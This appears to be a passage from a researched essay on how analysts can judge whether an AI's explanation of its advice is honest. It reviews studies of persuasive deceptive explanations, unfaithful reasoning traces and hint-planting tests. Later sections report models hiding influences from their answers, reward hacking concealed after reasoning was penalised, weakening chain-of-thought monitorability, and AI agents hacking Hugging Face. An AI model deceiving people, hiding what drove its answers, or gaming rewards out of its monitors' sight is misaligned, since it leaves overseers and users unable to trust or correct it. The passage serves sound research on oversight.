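The title of the 2025 paper claims that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones, which is a stronger claim than the pilot made. Other researchers, including Marusich and colleagues, have repeated it without qualification. The evidence is a comparison of how far people moved their ratings, in either direction, after reading an explanation. Honest explanations moved ratings by an average of 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones. Deceptive explanations moved them by 0.40 and 0.29 points more, respectively. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they hadn't committed to it before seeing the data.

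A bigger problem is that people who are already right can't move their ratings as far toward the correct answer. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can go down by only one point when an honest explanation confirms that view, but can go up by three when a deceptive one disputes it. People who already agree with a verdict also have little reason to change their rating.

If nearly all revisions went towards the AI's verdict, the published figures imply that participants started at about 2.0 on false headlines and 3.25 on true ones. On false headlines, honest explanations would then have moved people about 40% of the distance they could have moved, and deceptive ones about 23%. On true headlines, the figures would be roughly 30% for honest explanations and 40% for deceptive ones. By this rough measure, deceptive explanations keep their advantage only on true headlines.

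A better test would start with people who are unsure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it in conversation. In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Their average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. A second study with the ordinary GPT-4o gave a similar result.

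There is decent evidence that deceptive arguments persuade about as well as honest ones, but little evidence that they persuade better. An analyst therefore probably can't tell them apart by how convincing they feel. Participants in the first study rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 out of 5, although fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. Costello and colleagues note that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the arguments for those theories supported something they were already inclined to accept. An analyst who already suspects that a missile unit is present would be similarly inclined to accept an argument that it is.

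The headline experiment has other limits. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, and the researchers used only the drafts that ranked best on similarity to the headline and lack of repetition. This selection is fairly realistic, since someone running a disinformation campaign would also choose among drafts, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to how often an unfiltered model writes an invalid explanation.

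### Contradictions within an answer

A contradiction is easier to define than a weak inference. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, defines a contradiction as two claims in the same answer that can't both be true of the same thing under the same conditions, where neither claim is withdrawn.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants treated contradictions as a warning and often asked follow-up questions to resolve them. One noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

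The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers were right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of people who gave the same answer as Theta:

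| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. However, the sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants got the answer right 37% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24% if they hadn't.

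Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of people accepted the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

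That is a real benefit, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. People agreed with wrong answers about as often (73%) when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation brings.

Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in GPT-4o's text rather than inserting them, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may differ from the other nine in ways that also affected agreement. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, which suggests that contradictions may be a sign of a wrong answer. But if they were equally likely in explanations for right and wrong answers, all three would still occur with wrong answers about one time in nine. The experiment also can't show whether contradictions would have led people to reject good advice, because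 none of the right answers came with one.

### Readers who miss the flaw

Readers seem to notice flawed reasoning more often when asked to judge it, which may be why contradictions fooled so few participants in *Critical or Compliant?*. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition or a false choice between two options. Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84. Those with a fallacy averaged 2.40 when participants weren't told who had written them, so people did notice something wrong.

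The gap shrank by about two thirds when a label said that a person had written the comments. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 3.37 when labelled "human with AI assistance" and 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, although the text was identical. This is mildly reassuring for someone who reads advice directly from an AI, but less so for an officer further up the chain who receives the same argument after an analyst has tidied it and put a name on it. Participants were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not a fallacy was present, so they couldn't use their own confidence to tell when they had missed one. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that emotional framing by language models made people worse at detecting fallacies.

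Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to recognise invalid arguments. They didn't train anyone in their own experiment, but they cite earlier work in which an AI system turned its explanations into questions. People who got these questions spotted logically flawed statements better than people who got ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) also proposes teaching through Socratic questions.

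This kind of training probably helps people catch bad arguments, but it helps them catch dishonest advisers only if those advisers argue worse than honest ones. The balanced headline set can't show whether dishonest advisers argue worse.

Software could help find these flaws. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them for the reader. Nahar and colleagues had three language models rate their comments, and the author label barely changed the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at telling good comments from fallacious ones, rating the good ones 1.24 points higher. The gap was about 0.7 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The label influenced people more than it influenced the models, but people who saw no label rated the good comments about 1.4 points higher, a larger gap than for any of the models.

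### Honest advisers who reason badly, and liars who reason well

Half of the honest headline explanations were invalid, so an analyst who treated invalid reasoning as a sign of deception would dismiss a lot of good advice. For example, GPT-3 correctly rejected a headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, but its reason was that Barack Obama had won it in 2009. Someone wins the prize almost every year, so Obama's win doesn't show that Fauci never won. GPT-3 also said that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators because it has more than the Chrysler Building.

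A liar can easily make an argument valid by asserting something that settles the question. One deceptive explanation denied that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. The only reason it gave was that the House had not passed or even considered such a bill. Danry and colleagues correctly classed this argument as valid, since the verdict follows if the statement is true. In the missile case, a liar could likewise write "the intercept contains the brigade's call sign, and only that brigade uses it", whether or not the intercept exists.

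The conspiracy experiments suggest that false claims of this sort account for much of the persuasion. In the first study, automated fact-checking rated 26.5% of the model's claims as false when it promoted a theory and 11.8% when it debunked one. In a third study, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell to 5.9%, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the claims would have missed the false ones.

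True conclusions may still be easier to argue for, at least for people. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders did significantly better defending true claims than false ones, but AI persuaders did not. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they believe is false. If so, readers who learned to judge arguments by listening to people may expect AI to have a weakness it doesn't have.

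### Whether stronger models still leave such flaws

Newer models make fewer errors of logic. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission exam, which mostly tests reasoning. GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered 97.4% of 77 questions correctly on one official test. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of questions in a larger set, so asking again would often have shown that they were unsure. On the official test, the strongest models made the same few mistakes every time, so an analyst who got five matching answers from one of them would have learned little about whether it was right.

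Contradictions inside a single explanation still occur, but the recent figures are hard to compare with Kim and colleagues' three in twelve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents choosing between waiting and eating, and counted a contradiction when one rationale contained statements in favour of both. Among agents that failed the task, the rate rose from 0.43% in the rationales with the least reasoning to 1.89% in those with the most. The measure is crude, since an agent might mention the merits of both options without contradicting itself, and the correlation was very weak. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that longer reasoning is more consistent.

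Mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer are more common in some settings. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found them in every configuration it examined, including at a rate of 17% for a DeepSeek model on one safety test. In most cases, the model had written a cursory line of reasoning, or text that didn't engage with the question, before picking a multiple-choice answer, rather than contradicting itself. On open-ended tasks, which are closer to an intelligence report, the reasoning tended to lead naturally into the answer.

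None of these studies measures how many flaws appear when a strong model defends a falsehood, which is the number the analyst needs. Kim and colleagues' method suggests that this number might depend on how well the model argues for the wrong answer. They got their wrong-answer explanations by asking GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct, and it sometimes gave true figures that contradicted that answer. A model that was better at the task could leave out the population of South America, and readers would then have no contradiction to find.

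## Tone, citations, length and stated confidence

When the logic of an explanation doesn't show whether the advice is honest, readers can still consider whether it sounds professional or chatty, whether it cites sources, how long it is, and how confident it sounds. People also judge one another by manner, and psychologists have measured how accurate those judgments are.

### What gives human liars away

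*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told truths from lies, was only 0.24, where zero means they couldn't tell them apart. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they usually disbelieved more of the truths as well, so the studies seem to have differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they could detect lies.

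*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) considers two reasons for this poor record: people may look for the wrong signs, or the real signs may be too weak to help. Both have some support. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as a tormented person who fidgets, avoids eye contact and can barely speak. But most lies are small and cause little guilt, and an honest person who fears being disbelieved can look just as tormented. They also describe DePaulo and colleagues' view that lying is an ordinary part of social life, so its signs are subtle. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, based partly on simulations, argues that publication bias and underpowered studies may make even the stronger cues in the literature look stronger than they are.

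A written report lacks body language, but Bond and DePaulo found that people who read a transcript detected lies about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched a silent video. The little useful information the judges had seems to have come mainly from the words.

A language model can easily produce detail and "complications", two verbal cues associated with telling the truth. According to Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, 72% of experts agreed that liars give fewer details than truth tellers. The psychologist Vrij also looks for complications, such as failing to spot a friend who was waiting at a different entrance. If somebody asks a model for a false account of a meeting, it can add details and invent a late train. Vrij's other cue is a mismatch between what a person says and the available evidence. Such a mismatch could still expose a model's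 false account, provided that the evidence comes from a source the model doesn't control.

### Sounding like an expert, or like a person

Tone is a cue that a machine can show. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, gave 285 US adults personal finance advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. The facts, figures, main reasons and recommendation stayed the same. The researchers also varied the label, so some people saw the planner's style under the wrong name or none.

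Style had the broadest effect on how people judged the advice, including how safe it seemed. The expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. Even without labels, people liked the planner's style best, although every version recommended the same thing.

Readers can misread warmth as well as polish. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026), 252 people in the UK each read three replies to health questions and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. Medical professionals on Reddit wrote the human replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. Participants got an average of 2.02 out of three right for back pain and 1.42 for diabetes, slightly below the 1.5 expected from guessing. People who had the condition, or lived with someone who had it, did no better than anyone else, and neither did people who had just practised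 on annotated examples with feedback.

Participants' comments suggest why diabetes was harder. Twenty-nine people noticed emotion in the AI-written diabetes advice, compared with one for back pain, and some took it as a sign of a human author. One participant found "a closeness and a certain intimacy" in the language. With only three questions on each condition, the difference may come from those particular replies.

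The experiment shows how a cue can lose its meaning, although spotting a machine is a different task from spotting a lie. Warmth used to indicate a human writer because only humans could write warmly. Shulman and colleagues also asked participants how to make the replies seem more human, and one suggested "more understanding and empathy". Someone who wanted to disguise machine-written advice could follow such suggestions.

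### Wrong answers in a persuasive style

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested several features of style together, using explanations that argued for wrong answers. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform and gave each 40 multiple-choice exam questions. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation by the language model Llama 3.3. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said whether they had based it on the explanation, their own knowledge or their general trust in AI.

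The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and format. They reasoned in forms such as steps, an analogy or a what-if scenario. Their evidence could be citations and statistics, equations, or neither. The tone was neutral, empathetic or flattering, and the format was either plain prose or something more visual, such as bullet points or a table.

The study's main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

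trust miscalibration gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers with benign explanations

Readers who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means that they trust both equally, and a positive gap means that they trust the wrong answers more. These are the results, with the averages for right answers to medium and hard questions worked out from the paper's regression:

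| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| *Basis for trust* | | | |
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| *Difficulty* | | | |
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| *Subject* | | | |
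| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Maths and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. That is true of the ratings based on the explanation, which made up about 65% of the total. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers somewhat less, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, though most of that ability seems to have come from what they already knew.

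Participants chose for each question whether they were going by the explanation or their own knowledge, which makes the comparison between the two groups less reliable than it looks. Someone who remembered the right answer would naturally credit their own knowledge, so their rating would not count among those based on the explanation. The ratings left in that group would mostly come from people who hadn't noticed anything wrong. This sorting may explain some of the similarity between 4.53 and 4.59.

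The results for question difficulty don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones when the questions were easy, but slightly more when the questions were hard. An analyst who asks an AI about a clearing that nobody can visit is asking something more like a hard question.

The differences between fields are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that persuasive explanations work best in fact-driven fields and worst where people have to reason or weigh evidence. But history is also fact-driven, and participants were suspicious of wrong answers about it. They may have known more about history and politics than about medicine and business.

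Education made some difference too. The gap was between −0.53 and −0.57 for people with a bachelor's degree or higher, and between −0.19 and −0.26 for everyone else. Most of this difference came from right answers, which graduates trusted more. Average trust in wrong answers was about 4.3 to 4.5 at every level of education, so a degree seems to have helped people recognise good answers more than resist bad ones.

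### Which styles persuaded most

In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those with no outside evidence. They also generally trusted a neutral tone more than empathy or flattery. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous explanations imitate how experts communicate, which fits what Kapadia and colleagues found about financial advice.

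The evidence linking citations to a high trust miscalibration gap is stronger than the evidence for a neutral tone. The researchers ranked combinations of features by this gap and listed the ten highest and ten lowest. The highest, at +0.91, combined citations with step-by-step reasoning, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Citations appear in four of the top ten combinations and none of the bottom ten, while a neutral tone appears in six of each.

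All of the bottom ten combinations used equations. But the researchers used equations only for maths and logic questions, where people were already suspicious of wrong answers, so this doesn't show that equations put people off. The individual rankings also rest on very little data. The four features allow 126 combinations, 42 of them with equations. Participants gave 826 ratings to wrong answers in maths and logic, so if the study used all 42, each had at most about 20 ratings on average. With so many small groups, some will rank very high or very low by chance.

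The study's participants reported their trust but didn't have to act on it, and the Eurovision experiment showed that people can report more trust in an AI while following it less. The statistical tests for difficulty and subject also treated some 7,700 ratings as independent, although they came from only 205 people. Small differences, such as the 0.20 for hard questions, are therefore less certain than the paper's figures suggest.

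The researchers also filtered the explanations before anyone saw them. A small language model scored how convincing each one was, and the researchers removed the weakest after checking them by hand. Wrong answers are presumably harder to defend, so the filter probably removed more of their explanations and narrowed the gap. Like Danry and colleagues' selection of drafts, this filtering suits a test of deception but makes the study a poor guide to how much people would trust a model's ordinary mistakes.

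### A citation on the page and a citation checked

The study measured how seeing a citation affects readers, and the task did not require participants to look it up. A language model can produce a citation whether or not the source exists. Readers often don't check, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source.

Suppose the report about the clearing cites an intercept by its number, and we had put the chance of deception at 10%. If honest and deceptive reports include such citations equally often, the citation alone shouldn't change that estimate.

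The citation becomes useful when the analyst checks it against the record. Suppose that among reports citing an intercept, the record is missing or doesn't support the claim in 70% of deceptive reports and 15% of honest ones. Honest reports sometimes fail because of clerical errors. With these invented figures, a failed check raises the chance of deception from 10% to 34%, and a successful one lowers it to just under 4%.

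A citation's usefulness depends on how thoroughly the analyst checks it. Confirming that the cited intercept exists takes seconds but catches only invented intercepts. Reading it for the call sign also catches false claims about what a real intercept contains. Finding out whether the call sign puts the brigade in this clearing rather than forty kilometres away may take an afternoon. A deceiver who expects the analyst to check only that the intercept exists can cite a real one that has nothing to do with the clearing.

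Fan and colleagues propose that software should look up every citation and figure in an explanation and mark each one as verified or unverifiable. They haven't tested the idea. It would spare readers some work, but the mark itself would also affect how much they trust the explanation. If the software confirms only that a record exists, "verified" could make an irrelevant intercept more convincing. And if the model that writes the explanation can also write the mark, the mark is no more reliable than the rest of the text.

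### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, the responses had three lengths. The briefest gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about 9 words. The others added an explanation, with a median of 24 to 34 words for the short version and 64 to 115 for the long one, depending on the model.

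People gave higher estimates when they saw a short explanation than when they saw none, and higher still when they saw a long one. The researchers tested whether the extra text helped people judge the answers by using AUC, the probability that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The evidence favoured no real difference between the two, so the extra text raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

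A language model can easily make an explanation longer or more polished. Extra length is useful only because it may give readers more statements to check, and it helps only those who check them.

### Stated confidence

The same experiment also varied how confident the model sounded, with responses that began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. People's estimates followed this wording closely for all three models and both kinds of question. The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so "not sure" was not a useful warning here, though it is reasonable in principle to treat it as one.

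Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found a similar effect with a single sentence. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, together with the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a deliberate error. Some of it ended with a sentence saying that the model was confident in its reasoning, or that it was unsure. These are the shares of answers that people accepted:

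| What varied | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Confident sentence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Unsure sentence | 84% |
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 86% |

Sounding confident rather than unsure made a difference of 12 percentage points, while correct rather than incorrect reasoning made a difference of only 8, even though one of the errors placed Miami in California. Tone clearly mattered, but with 68 people and six answers each, the study is too small to establish that it mattered more than whether the reasoning was correct.

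The study also can't show whether people were good at rejecting wrong answers. In the Miami example, the incorrect reasoning still ends with the right answer, that the city is not on the West Coast. Someone who rejected the answer because of the error would have rejected good advice. Participants valued expressions of doubt, and several said these helped them decide how far to trust the AI. Sun and colleagues warn that such expressions can mislead when they don't match the quality of the reasoning.

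Stated confidence becomes informative when it is tied to how often the system is right. The probability a language model assigns internally to its own answer can serve as a starting point. Steyvers and colleagues found that this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The internal probabilities evidently contained some information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

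The researchers then used their existing data to simulate what would happen if the wording did reflect the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so that "not sure" went with a low probability and "sure" with a high one. In this selection, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that worked this way. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are also several generations old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

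Better wording didn't help people choose better answers to the exam questions, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. An analyst might gain more from a warning that a report is doubtful, because the analyst can ask for another satellite pass before anyone acts on the report.

A developer can't assume that the internal number is accurate. Both models tended to be overconfident on the exam questions, while the model was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions. The usual remedy is to compare the system's figures with outcomes. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the reports it marks as 80% likely turn out to be right. The figures also have to be higher for the right reports than for the wrong ones. If a system is right about missile units 70% of the time and writes "70%" on every report, its figures are perfectly calibrated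 but don't help the analyst choose between two reports.

Even a figure that passes both tests measures error and reveals little about honesty. A deceiver can put "95%" on a false report, or "70%" to seem modest. Modesty may sometimes persuade people. In the study by Fan and colleagues, one of the ten most trusted combinations openly expressed uncertainty about a wrong answer, although few people can have rated it. The figure is harder to fake if separate software calculates it and the model that writes the explanation can't change it. Somebody must also have checked that software's figures against known outcomes for similar reports. If nobody ever learns what was in the clearings, that check is impossible, and "80%" means no more than "fairly sure".

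## Whether the explanation reports what actually produced the advice

A report can contain a valid argument, a real citation and a well-calibrated figure and still misstate why the system reached its conclusion. The system might have matched the clearing to an old list of missile sites, then given the axles as its reason. The analyst can't tell this from the finished report, but someone who can rerun the system on slightly different material can test for it.

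### Planting a hint

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding something to the input that might sway the system, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out a procedure that would also work for the missile unit:

1. Give the system the images and the intercept, and record its answer. Suppose it answers "bridge-laying trucks".
2. Give it the same material with one sentence added: "The brigade commander expects this to be a missile unit."
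3. Compare the two answers. The hint counts as an influence only if the answer has changed, and has changed to the one the hint named.
4. If it has, check whether the explanation says that the commander's expectation affected the answer.

Suppose the system's second report identifies a missile unit and cites the axles, the spacing and the call sign. All three were already in the material the first time, when the system's answer was trucks. These details may be true, but they don't explain why the answer changed.

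This matters even if the commander's view deserved some weight, because the commander will read the report as independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own guess.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer proves little. A proper test needs many cases and a control. Suppose the system calls the vehicles trucks in 100 test cases. With the commander's sentence added, 40 of the answers change to "missile unit", and 15 of those 40 reports give the commander's view as a reason. The faithfulness rate is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. Now suppose that adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather instead changes five answers to "missile unit". About five of the 40 changes would then probably have happened without the commander's sentence, so those reports had no influence to disclose, and the rate is closer to 15 ÷ 35, or 43%. Young set the models to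 their least random setting, which reduces this problem, but didn't include a control sentence.

The tester can also change an input that should matter. If the report cites six axles, the tester can change the vehicles to four-axle ones and run the system again. If the system still answers "missile unit", the axles may have counted for less than the report implies, or they may have counted but not been needed, because the spacing and the call sign were enough without them. To tell these apart, the tester has to remove the reasons in combination as well as one at a time.

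Both versions find only what somebody thinks to test for. A system could pass the test for the commander's opinion and still rely on the old list.

### How often models disclose the hint

Young traces this line of research to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed language models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the written steps can't have mattered much. The researchers found that how much the steps mattered varied widely from task to task.

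A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. As Young reports, the researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of openness. Rewarding the models for correct results improved disclosure a little, but the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

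Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 answers changed to match. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases overall, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

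The higher rates in the newer study don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in the newer one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed.

The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint contained | Traces that acknowledged it |
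|---|---|
| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The professor hint is the closest match to the commander, but its figure depends heavily on how one counts. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged a harder question, whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. So nearly all the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half, in the judge's view, presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. A missile report could likewise mention the commander's expectation as background and give the axles as the reason for its conclusion. Nobody labelled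 the traces by hand, so there are no human labels against which to check the two figures.

Whether a model discloses a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other systems do the same, one could rely on a shrewd commander's guesses for months without saying so, and the analyst would credit it with reading the images well.

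### What the trace contains and what the reader gets

These figures describe reasoning traces, but an analyst may see only the final report. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, this time in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | All hints | Professor's opinion |
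|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 58.8% |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 38.7% |
| Answer only | 0.5% | about 0% |
| Neither | 11.8% | 2.4% |

More than half the time, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the trace mentioned. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose traces contained the keywords in 93% of cases while its answers never did.

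Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", could easily turn up by chance, especially in a long trace. A short answer also leaves out most of what is in the trace, relevant or not. Young suspects that the omissions are a side effect of training rather than deliberate concealment, since rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to mention what influenced it. In either case, the analyst may be reading an answer that leaves out what influenced it.

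Asking the system directly may not reveal what produced its advice. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that inserted thoughts into models' traces, such as an instruction to avoid Einstein. The insertions reliably changed the responses, but the models rarely gave them as the reason. Disclosure was close to zero when the inserted thought was extreme, and higher but still limited when it was plausible. A system that has deferred to the commander might answer "no" when the analyst asks whether it did.

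The full trace may not be available. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold it, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

### Evidence that explanations do carry information

An explanation that omits one influence may still say something true about how the system works. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by asking whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do on similar questions:

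simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the second model sees the report on the clearing and has to predict the system's answers for 100 variations with different axle counts, spacing and intercepts. If it gets 70 right without the explanation and 78 with it, the gain is eight percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the paper did find that explanations help with such predictions. Such a gain is compatible with the failures in the hint tests, because an explanation can omit the commander and still score well if none of the 100 variations mentions the commander.

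*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a related test. A model proposes a small edit to the input that would change its answer, and the researchers check whether it does. For example, the system might say it would have answered "trucks" if the intercept had contained no call sign, which a tester can check in a minute by removing the call sign. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked.

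In Young's hint tests, by contrast, size explained almost none of the variation between models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more, but it also cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can predict its own answers well and follow its written steps closely without writing down everything that influenced it.

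Traces seem most reliable when the model can't do the task without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that reached this conclusion, and a third that found models often settle on an answer early but keep writing "performative" reasoning. So a trace is probably more informative about a hard problem, where the system has to combine several intercepts step by step, than about an image it recognises at once. MonitorBench similarly found that monitoring worked better when the decisive factor shaped the intermediate reasoning than when it affected only the final answer. If the commander's expectation affects only the final choice between "trucks" and "missile unit", the trace may show no sign of it.

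But newer models need their reasoning traces less. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI also reported that the model can now complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Google described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

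Even an incomplete trace can reveal a plan that the AI leaves out of its final answer. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught them if it had been running. But Davies and Bearman, who consider five indicators necessary for judging such monitoring, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one, and that most of the published results come from the developers' own private tests. This would make it hard for an intelligence agency to compare systems when choosing one.

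### When training penalises what the reasoning says

Training can also make traces less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an existing small training run, separate from any production model, that Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking) also covered the reasoning.

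Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

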